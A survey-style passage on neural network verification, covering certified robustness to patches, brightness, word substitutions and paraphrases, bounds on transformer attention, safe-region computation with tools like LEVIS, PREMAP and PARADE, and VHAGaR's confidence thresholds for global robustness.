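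Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, analysed patches on convolutional networks that classify traffic signs, house numbers and small photographs. They fix the patch's position and let each pixel in it take any colour. Their method computes which part of this input region is safe, so it can be useful even when some colourings fool the network. A claim about patches anywhere in the image would require repeating the analysis at every position.

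Some defences change the classifier to make robustness to patches easier to certify. One common design makes a separate prediction from each small window of the image and takes a majority vote. With 5-by-5 windows, an MNIST image produces 576 votes, and a 3-by-3 patch overlaps at most 49 windows. The patch can switch each of those windows' votes from the leading class to a rival, reducing the lead by two each time, so a lead of more than 98 votes survives every patch of that size in any position. Björklund and colleagues point out that smaller windows improve robustness but reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

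### Brightness, contrast and rotation

Changing an image's brightness can alter every pixel, but a single number determines all the changes. If f(x, δ) is image x brightened by δ, the attack set is

{f(x, δ) : 0 ≤ δ ≤ δ_max}

Brightening every pixel by the same amount moves an image along a line through the input space, except where pixels reach their maximum value. A bounding box around that line lets each pixel vary independently. Suppose the network picks the right class exactly when pixel a is brighter than pixel b, and their values are 0.5 and 0.4. If both brighten by the same amount, up to 0.2, a stays 0.1 brighter and the class stays right. But the box also contains an image in which only b brightens, to 0.6, which is a spurious counterexample because uniform brightening can't produce it.

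Verifiers can avoid the problem by adding a layer that computes the image from δ, so that the combined network has one input. They can then split the range of δ, which is as practical here as input splitting was on ACAS Xu. The number of cases still multiplies when an attacker can adjust several features, so three features split into ten parts each give 1,000 cases.

Rotation needs an extra approximation because each pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes. The verifier can enclose each curve between two linear formulas, which fit more tightly over a smaller range of angles.

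The best size for each part is hard to know in advance, because verification may fail on a large part and many small parts take too long. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) introduces VeeP, a tool that uses the results of earlier steps to predict whether the next step will succeed at a given size and how fast the verifier will cover the range. VeeP then picks the size with the fastest predicted coverage among those it expects to succeed.

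The tests of VeeP covered changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, on networks as large as AlexNet, a classifier for ordinary photographs. With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP certified an average of at least 96% of the largest certifiable range in 29 minutes. Repeatedly halving the failed parts certified 74% in 54 minutes, and cutting the range into equal parts certified 73% in 62 minutes. VeeP took about 1.2 times as long as an ideal method given the best size for every step in advance.

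### Replacing words in a sentence

Language models turn each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two papers from 2019 used embeddings to verify robustness to word substitutions: *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, by Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues. For each position in the sentence, the verifier encloses the embeddings of the original word and its substitutes in a box. Together these boxes form one box that contains every version of the sentence, and the verifier propagates it through the network using interval bounds.

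For a sentence of 20 words with five substitutes each, the verifier has to look up only 120 embeddings to cover all 3.7 × 10^15 versions. The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the sentence's length, but the box also contains points that match no word. If embeddings had two coordinates and three interchangeable words lay at (1,2), (2,3) and (1.5,1), the box would include (2,1), where there is no word.

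The convex hull of the embeddings, here the triangle between the three points, is smaller. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one hull per word to avoid listing combinations of synonyms. A linear formula reaches its maximum over a hull at one of the actual words, so the verifier can find the worst word at each position separately and add up the results. The bounds are therefore exact for the network's first linear layer, but they get looser in later layers because the bounds for different neurons can again come from different versions of the sentence.

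### Boxes around paraphrases

Word-by-word substitution doesn't cover paraphrases that change the order or number of words. To cover these, researchers can collect or generate paraphrases of a sentence, represent each whole paraphrase by a single embedding, and find the smallest box that contains all the embeddings. A verifier then tries to prove that a classifier gives every point in the box the same class. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for generating verification benchmarks of this kind.

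The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP uses boxes of this kind. It has 1,080 specifications, and each embedding has 30 numbers. The proof covers only the small classifier that takes the embedding as input, not the model that converts sentences into embeddings.

In 2026, safeNLP was fairly easy for the leading verifiers. Ladner and colleagues' totals imply that α,β-CROWN solved at least 96% of the benchmark, although most of NeuralSAT's errors also occurred there.

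These results concern boxes. *NLP Verification* (2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the difference between such a shape and the sentences it is supposed to represent. The gap has two parts, which have different consequences.

Most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence. Thirty points span at most 29 dimensions, so the convex hull of 30 paraphrases has no volume in a 30-dimensional space, while the box around them usually does. As with a relaxation, the extra points don't invalidate a proof, but they can make a proof attempt fail or produce a counterexample that doesn't correspond to any sentence. A "violated" result on safeNLP therefore doesn't show that any paraphrase can fool the classifier.

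The box can also miss valid paraphrases. A simple calculation illustrates how easily this happens. Suppose the verifier's developers draw n paraphrases at random, and a new one comes from the same source. Its value on any one coordinate falls between the smallest and largest earlier values with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). If the 30 coordinates vary independently, the chance that the new paraphrase lies inside the box is

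((n − 1)/(n + 1))^30

If the 30 coordinates vary independently, the chance that a new paraphrase falls inside the box is 0.2% for a box built from ten paraphrases and 55% for one built from a hundred. Real coordinates may not vary independently, so the actual chance could be higher. A proof for the box does not cover a paraphrase that falls outside the range on even one coordinate.

*NLP Verification* responds partly by rotating the box to fit the data. If three paraphrases lie at (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2), the ordinary box has an area of 4, while a box turned by 45 degrees shrinks to the line segment through them. A rotated box is a kind of zonotope, which is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed directions, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to verify language models.

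Rotating the box removes some points that match no sentence, but a tighter shape may exclude more valid paraphrases. *NLP Verification* therefore also proposes metrics for the embedding gap, so researchers can report its effects alongside their proofs. One simple check is to hold out some paraphrases and count how many fall inside the box. Without this count, a high verification rate could just mean that the boxes are very small.

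### Why attention is hard to bound

Most current language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different words. An attention head computes a score for each pair of words by multiplying two lists of numbers and adding the products. The softmax function converts a word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average information from the other words.

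Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, single out the products in attention as a source of difficulty. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but in attention both numbers in a product can change with the input. If z ranges from −1 to 1, for example, interval arithmetic puts z × z between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative.

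Softmax raises another combinatorial problem. If each of n uncertain scores is at its minimum or maximum, there are 2^n combinations. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove in *Vertex-Softmax* that the largest possible weighted average always occurs at one of these combinations, with maximum scores for words whose values are above some cut-off and minimum scores for the rest. This is because raising a word's score increases the average only if that word's value is above the average. The verifier can therefore sort the words by value and check only n + 1 combinations, one for each possible cut-off.

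For example, suppose three words have the values 0, 1 and 4, and each can have an unscaled weight from 1 to 3. A weight of 3 on the last word and 1 on the others gives a weighted average of (0 + 1 + 12)/5 = 2.6. Raising the second word's weight to 3 as well gives about 2.1, and equal weights give about 1.7, so the maximum is 2.6.

The requirement that the weights add up to 1 also helps. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the third is at least 0.2, so when the first is 0.5, the second can be at most 0.3. The first word therefore always receives at least 0.2 more attention than any other.

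### Proofs about language models

Zhang and colleagues applied their method to BERT-tiny, a small sentiment classifier, and to GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They let every coordinate of every word's embedding change by up to ε. Many of their claims concern attention inside the model rather than its output, typically that one head gives the most attention to the same word throughout the region.

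Earlier research identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that link repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested these heads on 60 sentences containing a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, they certified one head on all 60 sentences and the other on only one sentence. At 0.001, the first head still passed on 95% of sentences, but at 0.002 it failed too. Both heads often behave as described on the original sentences, so the difference is hard to see by inspecting single inputs.

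The proofs for the first layer are fully analytical. Results for deeper layers and for the whole model rely on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimate from samples and then multiply by 1.5 or 2 for safety. They describe all their certificates as sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests. But a sampled estimate can still miss the worst case, so the deeper-layer and whole-model results are not strict proofs. The method also has an analytical error bound, but it is much looser. On a small four-layer transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the analytical bound.

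On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks and random sampling found no violation in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) covers all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small with relative perturbations from 0.001 to 0.05, but treats one head at a time. Certifying each head separately doesn't certify the model's output, because the inputs of later heads depend on the outputs of earlier ones.

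Researchers often interpret language models with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a short list of features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff study how far the autoencoder's reconstruction of GPT-2's internal values can differ from the original values when someone rewords the sentence. An attack gives a lower limit on the largest difference, and a verifier gives a proven upper limit, which in layer 1 is typically below 1 in every coordinate. Both limits grow in later layers, so loose bounds alone don't explain the loss of accuracy there.

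Training the layer-6 autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the upper limit by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. They also note that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they build a separate region at each layer from the internal values of known paraphrases instead of carrying one region through all the layers. A new combination of synonyms could produce internal values outside those regions.

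These perturbations are much smaller than real changes in wording. Zhang and colleagues found that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest word substitution, so the ball would have to be roughly 14 to 33 times as wide to include even one other sentence. In one test on BERT-tiny, two attention heads passed every check on balls with ε = 0.002. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ball with a region built from five paraphrases, the share of cases in which a head was certified to keep its attention on the same word fell to 43% to 57% for one head and 0% to 57% for the other, depending on the set of paraphrases.

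Some of these failures may reflect real changes in the model's behaviour. Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a dictionary synonym and found that GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of cases. A tighter verifier could not certify those cases, because the synonym does change the prediction.

Simpler architectures make exact bounds possible, but relating those bounds to edits of real text remains a problem. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses a classifier that reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal state with a fixed matrix. Its output is linear in each embedding, so the verifier can compute the exact output range without a relaxation. At each step, the existing uncertainty grows or shrinks by a factor that depends on the matrix. If the factor is 0.9, the total uncertainty stays below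 ten times what one word adds, however long the text. If it is 1.1, the total after 100 words can be almost 138,000 times what one word adds. The method therefore constrains the matrix to keep this factor below 1, but it still needs a separate calibration to determine which text edits a given change in the embeddings represents.

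## Computing which regions are safe

In most of the work described so far, a person chooses a region and a verifier tries to prove a claim about all of it. A single counterexample ends the attempt, even if almost all of the region is safe. Other methods start from the network and the required output, and try to compute the safe set, which contains every input in the domain whose output meets the requirement.

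For example, suppose the network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) takes inputs between 0 and 1, and an input is safe if the output is at most 1.5. When x1 is at least x2, the output is 2·x1, so the input is safe if x1 is at most 0.75. When x1 is less than x2, the output is x1 + x2, so the input is safe if this sum is at most 1.5. The safe set is therefore the unit square without a strip on the right and a small triangle at the top, and its area is about 0.72.

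In a larger network, the safe set can have a separate piece for each activation pattern, and some pieces may not touch the others. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing such a set exactly is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem rather than deciding whether one exists. Practical methods therefore compute part of the safe set and estimate their coverage, the share of the set's volume they have found.

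### Building the region from balls

Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEVIS*, build up the safe set from balls. For a given centre c, they solve an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖x − c‖ over all inputs x that violate the requirement

The solution is the nearest counterexample, so every input closer to c is safe. The exact version is a mixed-integer program in which each ReLU has a variable that equals 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when inactive.

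The size of the largest safe ball depends on its centre. In the two-input example, an L∞ ball is a square. The largest safe square centred at (0.5, 0.5) has sides of 0.5 and covers 35% of the safe set. Moving the centre to (0.375, 0.375) allows a square with sides of 0.75, which covers 78%.

The first search method, LEVIS-α, looks for a good centre. It finds counterexamples in several directions, including opposite ones, moves the centre to their average, and repeats until the radius stops changing. Chehade and colleagues prove that the final ball touches the edge of a bounded safe set in at least two places, but not that it is the largest ball possible.

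The second, LEVIS-β, adds more balls:

1. From the centre of a known ball, find the first counterexample in a chosen direction.
2. Place a new centre in that direction, just inside the ball's surface.
3. If another ball already covers this point, move it halfway towards the counterexample and check again.
4. Compute the largest safe ball around the new centre and add it to the collection.
5. If that ball is tiny, restart from a random safe point, which may lie in a separate piece of the safe set.

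Chehade and colleagues tested both methods on a network with three inputs and fewer than 100 neurons, which predicts power flows in a small electricity grid. LEVIS-α found balls with radii three to nine times as large as those from two simpler methods. Most of the balls LEVIS-β found were small and lay near the edge of the safe set, because large balls leave gaps there.

They also tested LEVIS on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using networks with 894 neurons. An exact solver took 10.5 seconds per ball on MNIST and 17.5 on CIFAR-10. A faster solver took 1.3 and 6.0 seconds, or 7.8 and 2.9 times as fast. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Chehade and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 17 times, much more than in these tests.

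The faster solver weakens the guarantee. It first uses a method for smooth problems to find a nearby counterexample, then searches exactly over the few neurons whose state is still ambiguous, keeping the others fixed. If those fixed neurons have different states at a closer counterexample, the solver can miss it, and the "safe" ball will then contain it. Chehade and colleagues state this limitation, although elsewhere they describe every point in their regions as guaranteed. In their tests, the solver's error was at most 0.004, but most of the MNIST balls had a radius below 0.07.

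Covering the whole safe set with balls is realistic for a network with three inputs but not for one with 784. An L∞ ball with a radius of 0.07 fills at most 0.14^784, or about 10^−669, of the space of MNIST images. Chehade and colleagues report the radii of their balls but not their coverage.

### Running the bounds backwards

Balls fit slanted edges poorly. Linear bounds can fit them better, and one bound can certify a large region at once. For the two-input network, an upper bound over the whole square was

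f ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5

An ordinary verifier computes the largest value of this formula. To find safe inputs, one can instead solve for where the formula is at most 1.5, which gives 3·x1 + x2 ≤ 2. Every input in this part of the square is safe. This inner approximation has an area of 0.5, so it covers 70% of the safe set.

A lower bound on f gives a region that contains the whole safe set. Because f is always at least 2·x1, every safe input has x1 ≤ 0.75. The region where x1 ≤ 0.75 is an outer approximation with an area of 0.75, slightly more than that of the safe set. Every input outside it is unsafe, whereas an inner approximation contains only safe inputs.

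Splitting on a neuron improves both. If the second neuron is active, the safe inputs are those with x1 ≤ 0.75. If it is inactive, they are those with x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5. Together, these two pieces are exactly the safe set.

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that lead to them. PREMAP, a tool that Björklund and colleagues improved in 2025, approximates the preimage using branch and bound. At each step, it picks the subproblem with the largest uncovered volume of safe inputs, splits it on a neuron and computes a new inner approximation for each half. It adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to include as much safe volume as possible. Users can stop PREMAP at any time and keep the regions it has found.

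PREMAP estimates volume by random sampling. In the two-input example, about 719 of 1,000 random points would be safe and about 500 would lie in the first inner approximation, so the approximation covers an estimated 70% of the safe region. After many splits, each piece contains few of the original points, so the improved version draws new ones. It starts at a point inside the piece, chooses a random direction, moves to a random point along that line within the piece, and repeats.

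Linear bounds prove that the regions are safe, but their coverage is only an estimate. Björklund and colleagues call their quantitative guarantees exact rather than statistical, yet their algorithm uses sample counts to decide when it has covered enough. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) notes that methods of this kind have no theoretical guarantee of coverage and must check it by sampling, which makes them harder to scale.

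Björklund and colleagues compared the old and new versions on five small controllers, splitting only on neurons and allowing ten minutes per run. The target was 90% coverage for the first two and 75% for the others:

| Controller | Coverage, old | Coverage, new | Seconds, old | Seconds, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 91.6% | 91.8% | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 90.5% | 93.1% | 5.57 | 0.16 |
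| Lunar lander | 57.4% | 75.0% | 600 | 37 |
| Cart and pole | 42.4% | 75.0% | 600 | 118 |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | 0% | 20.7% | 600 | 596 |

The last two are easier to approximate by splitting inputs, so these results don't show the best that PREMAP can do on them.

They also applied PREMAP to traffic-sign classifiers, allowing changes only within a patch of the image. The patches measured between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels, so only 27 to 108 of the 3,072 inputs could change. On a network with 900 hidden neurons, the new version reached 90% coverage in 408 of 500 cases. On a convolutional network with 28,800 neurons in its first layer alone, it reached 90% coverage in 358 cases, compared with 244 for the old version. One bound was enough in many of these cases. Among the 342 harder ones, the new version succeeded in 185 and the old one in 54.

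Approximating the unsafe set also helps developers retrain a controller's safety certificate on states where it fails. An attack finds individual states of this kind. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* instead enumerates regions that cover a chosen share of all such states, such as 95%, which reduces the number of training rounds.

### Regions in which every input fools the network

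Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, certify regions in which the network misclassifies every image. An attacker might want such a region because a single adversarial image can stop working after a slight change in lighting or camera angle. Their method, PARADE, starts with a box that is too large and shrinks it:

1. Run an attack many times on one image and fit a box around the adversarial examples it finds.
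2. Compute a linear lower bound on how far the chosen wrong class's score exceeds every other score in the box. If the bound is positive throughout, the box is certified.
3. Otherwise, use a linear program to find a smaller box on which the minimum of this formula is closer to zero, while keeping the total width of the box's sides as large as possible.
4. Compute a new bound on the smaller box and repeat.

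Suppose the formula's minimum is −2 on the first box. PARADE might shrink the box until the minimum is −1.3, then compute a new formula, which is usually tighter because the box is smaller. Shrinking the first box until the original formula is never negative would certify it immediately, but would remove too much because the formula is loose on a large box.

The linear program can fix a few pixels at a single value and leave the others a wide range. A simpler method moves every side inwards by the same amount, which shrinks many pixels' ranges unnecessarily. Dimitrov and colleagues compared the two and counted a region as a success if it contained more than 1,000 images:

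| Network | Certified by PARADE | Median images per region | Certified by equal shrinking | Median images per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 53 of 53 | 10^121 | 41 | 10^24 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 32 of 32 | 10^494 | 31 | 10^339 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 28 of 29 | 10^137 | 15 | 10^9 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 44 of 44 | 10^486 | 28 | 10^360 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 36 of 36 | 10^573 | 26 | 10^380 |

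PARADE took about two minutes per region on the largest network, which had about 62,000 neurons. Even a region with 10^573 images is narrow, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the region allows an average of only about 1.5 options for each.

PARADE also works with combinations of rotation, scaling and other geometric changes. For these, it shrinks a box of three or four parameters, such as the angle and the scale, instead of a box of pixel values. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the regions for one combination typically contained more than 10^599 images and took about 23 minutes each to compute.

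Dimitrov and colleagues also tested whether sampling could replace the proof. They used an earlier method to find 24 regions in which at least 90% of sampled images were adversarial, with an average of 95.5%. In each region, they then sampled a box in the corner nearest the original image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half of the images were adversarial, and in nine of them none were. So even when most images sampled across a region are adversarial, part of the region may contain none.

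### Regions drawn from data

A large region, whether safe or unsafe, may contain no realistic inputs. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses labelled data to choose the regions. It groups nearby inputs into clusters and splits them until each cluster contains only one label. Each cluster defines a ball around its centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of its members from the centre. Reluplex then checks whether the network gives every point in the ball the cluster's label.

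DeepSafe grouped about 2.7 million labelled inputs for an ACAS Xu network into 7,100 clusters, not counting those with a single input. Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each. Reluplex proved 18 safe and found counterexamples in six. For nine others, it ruled out some wrong advisories but timed out on the rest. Experts on the system confirmed that some counterexamples were real errors but considered them minor borderline cases.

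The proofs cover less space than the clusters. Gopinath and colleagues measured the clusters with straight-line (L2) distance. Reluplex cannot handle L2 distance, so they verified an L1 ball instead, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. In five dimensions, an L1 ball fills about 5% of the L2 ball with the same radius.

On MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues checked the ten densest clusters and found counterexamples in all of them. In eight of the clusters, each of the nine wrong digits scored higher than the correct one on at least one input.

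Activation-pattern specifications define a region by which neurons its inputs make active or inactive, rather than by where the inputs lie in the input space. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) ran a network on all the MNIST training images of one digit and listed the neurons that were active on at least 99% of them or inactive on at least 99%. The region consists of every input that puts all the listed neurons in those states. Because the pattern fixes the states of many neurons, the verifier has fewer cases to check.

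For the digit 1, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every input in this region as a 1, however far the input is from any image. The region contained 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Geng and colleagues reported that balls around the training images cover 0% of the test images. Even the closest images of the same digit differed by more than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 competition.

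Lowering the threshold adds neurons to the list and shrinks the region. At 100%, the list includes only neurons that behave the same way in every training image of a 1, and the region contains 99% of the test images but also some misclassified inputs. At 95%, the region contains only 40% of the test images. The figure of 84% is also for an easy digit, because images of a 1 vary less than images of other digits. At the 99% threshold, the patterns for the other digits contained 71% to 82% of their test images.

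A small change can move an image out of the region, so covering 84% of unseen images does not mean that 84% are robust. One training image of a 1 had adversarial examples of three different classes within an L∞ distance of 0.2, all of them outside the pattern. Coverage can also be misleading because the pattern depends on the network's own behaviour. If the list included the network's prediction, the region could contain every image classified as a 1, but the proof would be trivial. A pattern of hidden neurons is more informative, but if an image of a 7 produces the pattern for a 1, the proof only shows that the network misclassifies it as a 1.

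Geng and colleagues therefore also combined patterns with balls, so that the claim covers only nearby inputs that follow the pattern. They took seven MNIST balls with known adversarial examples at ε = 0.05 or less. With the 99% pattern added, Marabou proved six of them safe at ε = 0.3. An attacker doesn't have to stay within the pattern, so these proofs are weaker than ordinary certificates at the same distance.

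In a later paper, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, shorten the list of neurons. One method removes a neuron from the list, checks whether the verifier can still prove the claim, and puts the neuron back if it can't. Each successful removal can only enlarge the region. They illustrate the effect on ACAS Xu with head-on encounters in which the correct advisory is "weak left":

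| Certified region | Share of the "weak left" area covered |
|---|---|
| Balls around three inputs | 4.2% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three | 7.6% |
| One pattern shared by the three | 10.6% |
| One pattern learned from the whole area | 26.4% |
| The same pattern with unneeded neurons removed | 32.4% |

Even the best pattern leaves two-thirds of the area uncovered. Geng and colleagues also estimated short patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, but current verifiers could not prove anything about them.

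### Verifying many balls together

Researchers still usually use balls to study how an attacker could alter particular images. They often certify hundreds of balls to compare networks, and many of the proofs repeat similar calculations. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen introduce BaVerLy, a verifier that checks several balls at once.

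A single box around several balls would be far too large, because even the two closest MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in some pixel. Images of the same class tend to become more similar in later layers, so BaVerLy joins the balls partway through the network:

1. Run the network on every image and group images of the same class with similar activation patterns.
2. For each ball in a group, compute separate bounds on the neurons up to a chosen layer. These bounds form a box of possible values at that layer.
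3. Search all the boxes in the group together for values that lead to a wrong class. If there are none, every ball in the group is safe.
4. If the search finds such values, identify the ball they came from and verify it separately from the first layer, since the counterexample may be spurious. Continue the search with the other balls.

BaVerLy is complete, so it eventually gives the same answers as checking each ball separately. In tests on sets of 100 images of the same class, it was 2.3 times as fast on average. The best result was on an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons at ε = 0.03, where the total time fell from about 24 hours to 6.

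Grouping saves the most time when the images have similar activation patterns and nearly all the balls are safe. If two images put a neuron in different states, that neuron is unstable for the group, which makes the joint search harder. Each suspicious ball also needs its own proof. On the five sets where fewer than 90% of the balls were safe, BaVerLy was only 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as checking them one by one. It learns suitable group sizes as it runs, up to four or eight balls. Choosing the sizes at random took 1.5 to 4.5 times as long.

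BaVerLy's joint proof also covers any unseen input whose values at the chosen layer fall inside one of the boxes. An earlier method called shared certificates stores similar boxes and uses them to shorten later proofs. But a verifier still has to compute bounds for each new ball up to that layer to check whether the ball fits inside a box. If it doesn't fit, the earlier proofs don't cover it.

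## VHAGaR: a confidence level above which no input can be flipped

Global robustness would cover the inputs outside the certified balls. But its simplest form requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class, and no useful classifier satisfies this.

To see why, suppose we fade an MNIST image that the classifier labels 2 into one that it labels 3, in ten equal steps. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so no pixel changes by more than 0.1 in a step. The label is 2 at the start and 3 at the end, so at least one step must change it. The images before and after that step are within an L∞ distance of 0.1 but have different labels. The same argument works for a smaller ε, with more steps. The images in the middle of the fade may look like neither digit, but they belong to the domain.

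The argument works only if the perturbation can make each step. A fixed change, such as blackening one corner, can't always do this, and a classifier that ignores that corner is robust to the change on every input. Such cases are rare, so researchers have looked for weaker definitions of robustness that a good classifier could satisfy.

### Repairing the definition

One repair is to make the claim only where the network is confident. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require for all inputs x and x′ that

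‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ ⇒ class(x) = class(x′)

Here conf(x) is the softmax probability of the winning class, and κ is a threshold. A good network should have low confidence near its decision boundaries, so the definition excludes flips there.

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues called this version asymmetric because only x has to be confident. They proposed a symmetric version that also requires conf(x′) > κ. Suppose a network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog, and a small change makes it 60% confident in a cat. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. The symmetric property is weaker, but it makes sense if a person reviews every prediction below 80%. The system would then never act on the cat prediction, although an attacker could still force a review.

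A classifier with one input x and two scores, x and 0, shows how much the choice between the asymmetric and symmetric properties affects the threshold. It predicts the first class when x is positive, and the gap between its scores is |x|. With ε = 1.5, the asymmetric property holds once the threshold on the gap reaches 1.5, or a confidence of about 82%. The symmetric property needs a threshold of only 0.75, or about 68%, because two confident inputs on opposite sides of 0 are at least twice the threshold apart.

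A network can also abstain when its top two scores are too close, which has much the same effect as a threshold.

The 2017 definition by Katz and colleagues limits the change in each score to less than δ, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still uses a similar one. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that it cannot capture whether the class changes. But if every score changes by less than δ, the gap between any two scores shrinks by less than 2δ, so an input whose top score leads the others by at least 2δ cannot change class. This threshold may be much higher than necessary, because the largest change in a score may occur on an input where the top score is far ahead.

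Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, narrow the domain itself to realistic inputs by using generative models, networks that turn random numbers into images. They train one model for each digit and require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier correctly labels the images produced by a random draw and by all draws within ε of it. This avoids the boundary problem because a model that generates only 8s never crosses from one digit to another. But ε now measures distance between the random numbers, not between images, so the definition relies on similar numbers producing similar images.

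It also relies on the generator. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who identified 96 correctly. The other four were unreadable or looked like the wrong digit, so a perfect score from a classifier would be a bad sign. Estimating the probability to within about one percentage point takes 10,000 local robustness checks, or three and a half days at 30 seconds each. Fijalkow and Gupta searched for counterexamples instead, and their attacks found some in less than a minute.

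Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, look at the shape of the area each class occupies. They treat a small isolated patch of one class, or a thin piece protruding into another, as a region of adversarial examples, but accept ordinary boundaries. Someone has to decide what counts as small or thin. Finding all the regions also requires a special type of network with fewer activation patterns. In such a network, a layer of ten neurons in five groups has at most 31 patterns, compared with 1,024 for ten ReLUs.

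### The smallest safe threshold

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen chose the first repair but measure confidence differently. Their confidence in a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class. They also don't ask the user for a threshold. Their verifier, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest δ that satisfies

confidence of x in class c ≥ δ ⇒ the perturbed x stays in class c

for every input x and every allowed amount of the perturbation. A user can then run the network on a new input, compute the gap and compare it with δ. If the gap is large enough, the proof already covers that input and no further verification is necessary.

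An example is the two-input network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). Let f be the score of class A, and give class B a constant score of 1, so the confidence in A is f − 1 and can't exceed 1. The perturbation sets x2 to 0. When x1 is at least x2, the output stays at 2·x1. When x1 is less than x2, the output falls from x1 + x2 to 2·x1. VHAGaR counts a tie as a loss, so A loses its lead if x1 is 0.5 or less. The most confident input for which this happens is (0.5, 1), where f falls from 1.5 to 1. Every input with a confidence above 0.5 is therefore safe, and this threshold is half of the maximum confidence.

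This example finds the threshold by looking for the most confident input that the perturbation can flip. VHAGaR does the same, because a solver can search for one input but can't directly handle a condition on infinitely many. The threshold differs from that input's confidence only by the smallest step the computer can represent.

### How VHAGaR searches

Like the exact version of LEVIS, VHAGaR uses a mixed-integer program:

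1. Create two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the perturbed input, and link their inputs. For a black square, pixels inside it are 0 in the second copy and all other pixels are equal in both.
2. Give every ReLU in each copy a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the value before the ReLU is z, with limits l and u, the output y must satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a). With a = 1 these conditions make y equal to z, and with a = 0 they make it 0.
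3. Maximise δ, subject to two conditions: class c leads every other class by at least δ in the first copy, and a chosen wrong class wins in the second.
4. Repeat for each wrong class, and take the largest δ.

Letting the variable a take any value between 0 and 1 reduces the conditions in step 2 to the triangle relaxation. A solver can therefore compute an upper bound on δ from a linear program and lower it by fixing more of the variables. Every flipped input it finds gives a lower bound. Users can stop the solver at any time and read both bounds. Inputs with a confidence above the upper bound are proved safe, there is a known counterexample at the lower bound, and anything in between is undecided.

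The second copy doubles the number of 0-or-1 variables, and the worst-case running time is exponential in that number. VHAGaR reduces the work by finding dependencies between the copies. In the two-input network, setting x2 to 0 cannot lower x1 − x2. If the second neuron is active in the first copy, it must also be active in the second, so the solver can skip the case where it is active only in the first. In a convolutional network, each neuron in the first layer depends on a small window of the image. A neuron whose window doesn't touch the black square has the same value in both copies, so it needs only one variable.

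VHAGaR carries these relations from layer to layer. Where that fails, it may solve a small optimisation problem to check whether a neuron's value in one copy is always at least as large as in the other. It compares only matching neurons, because comparing every pair would take too long.

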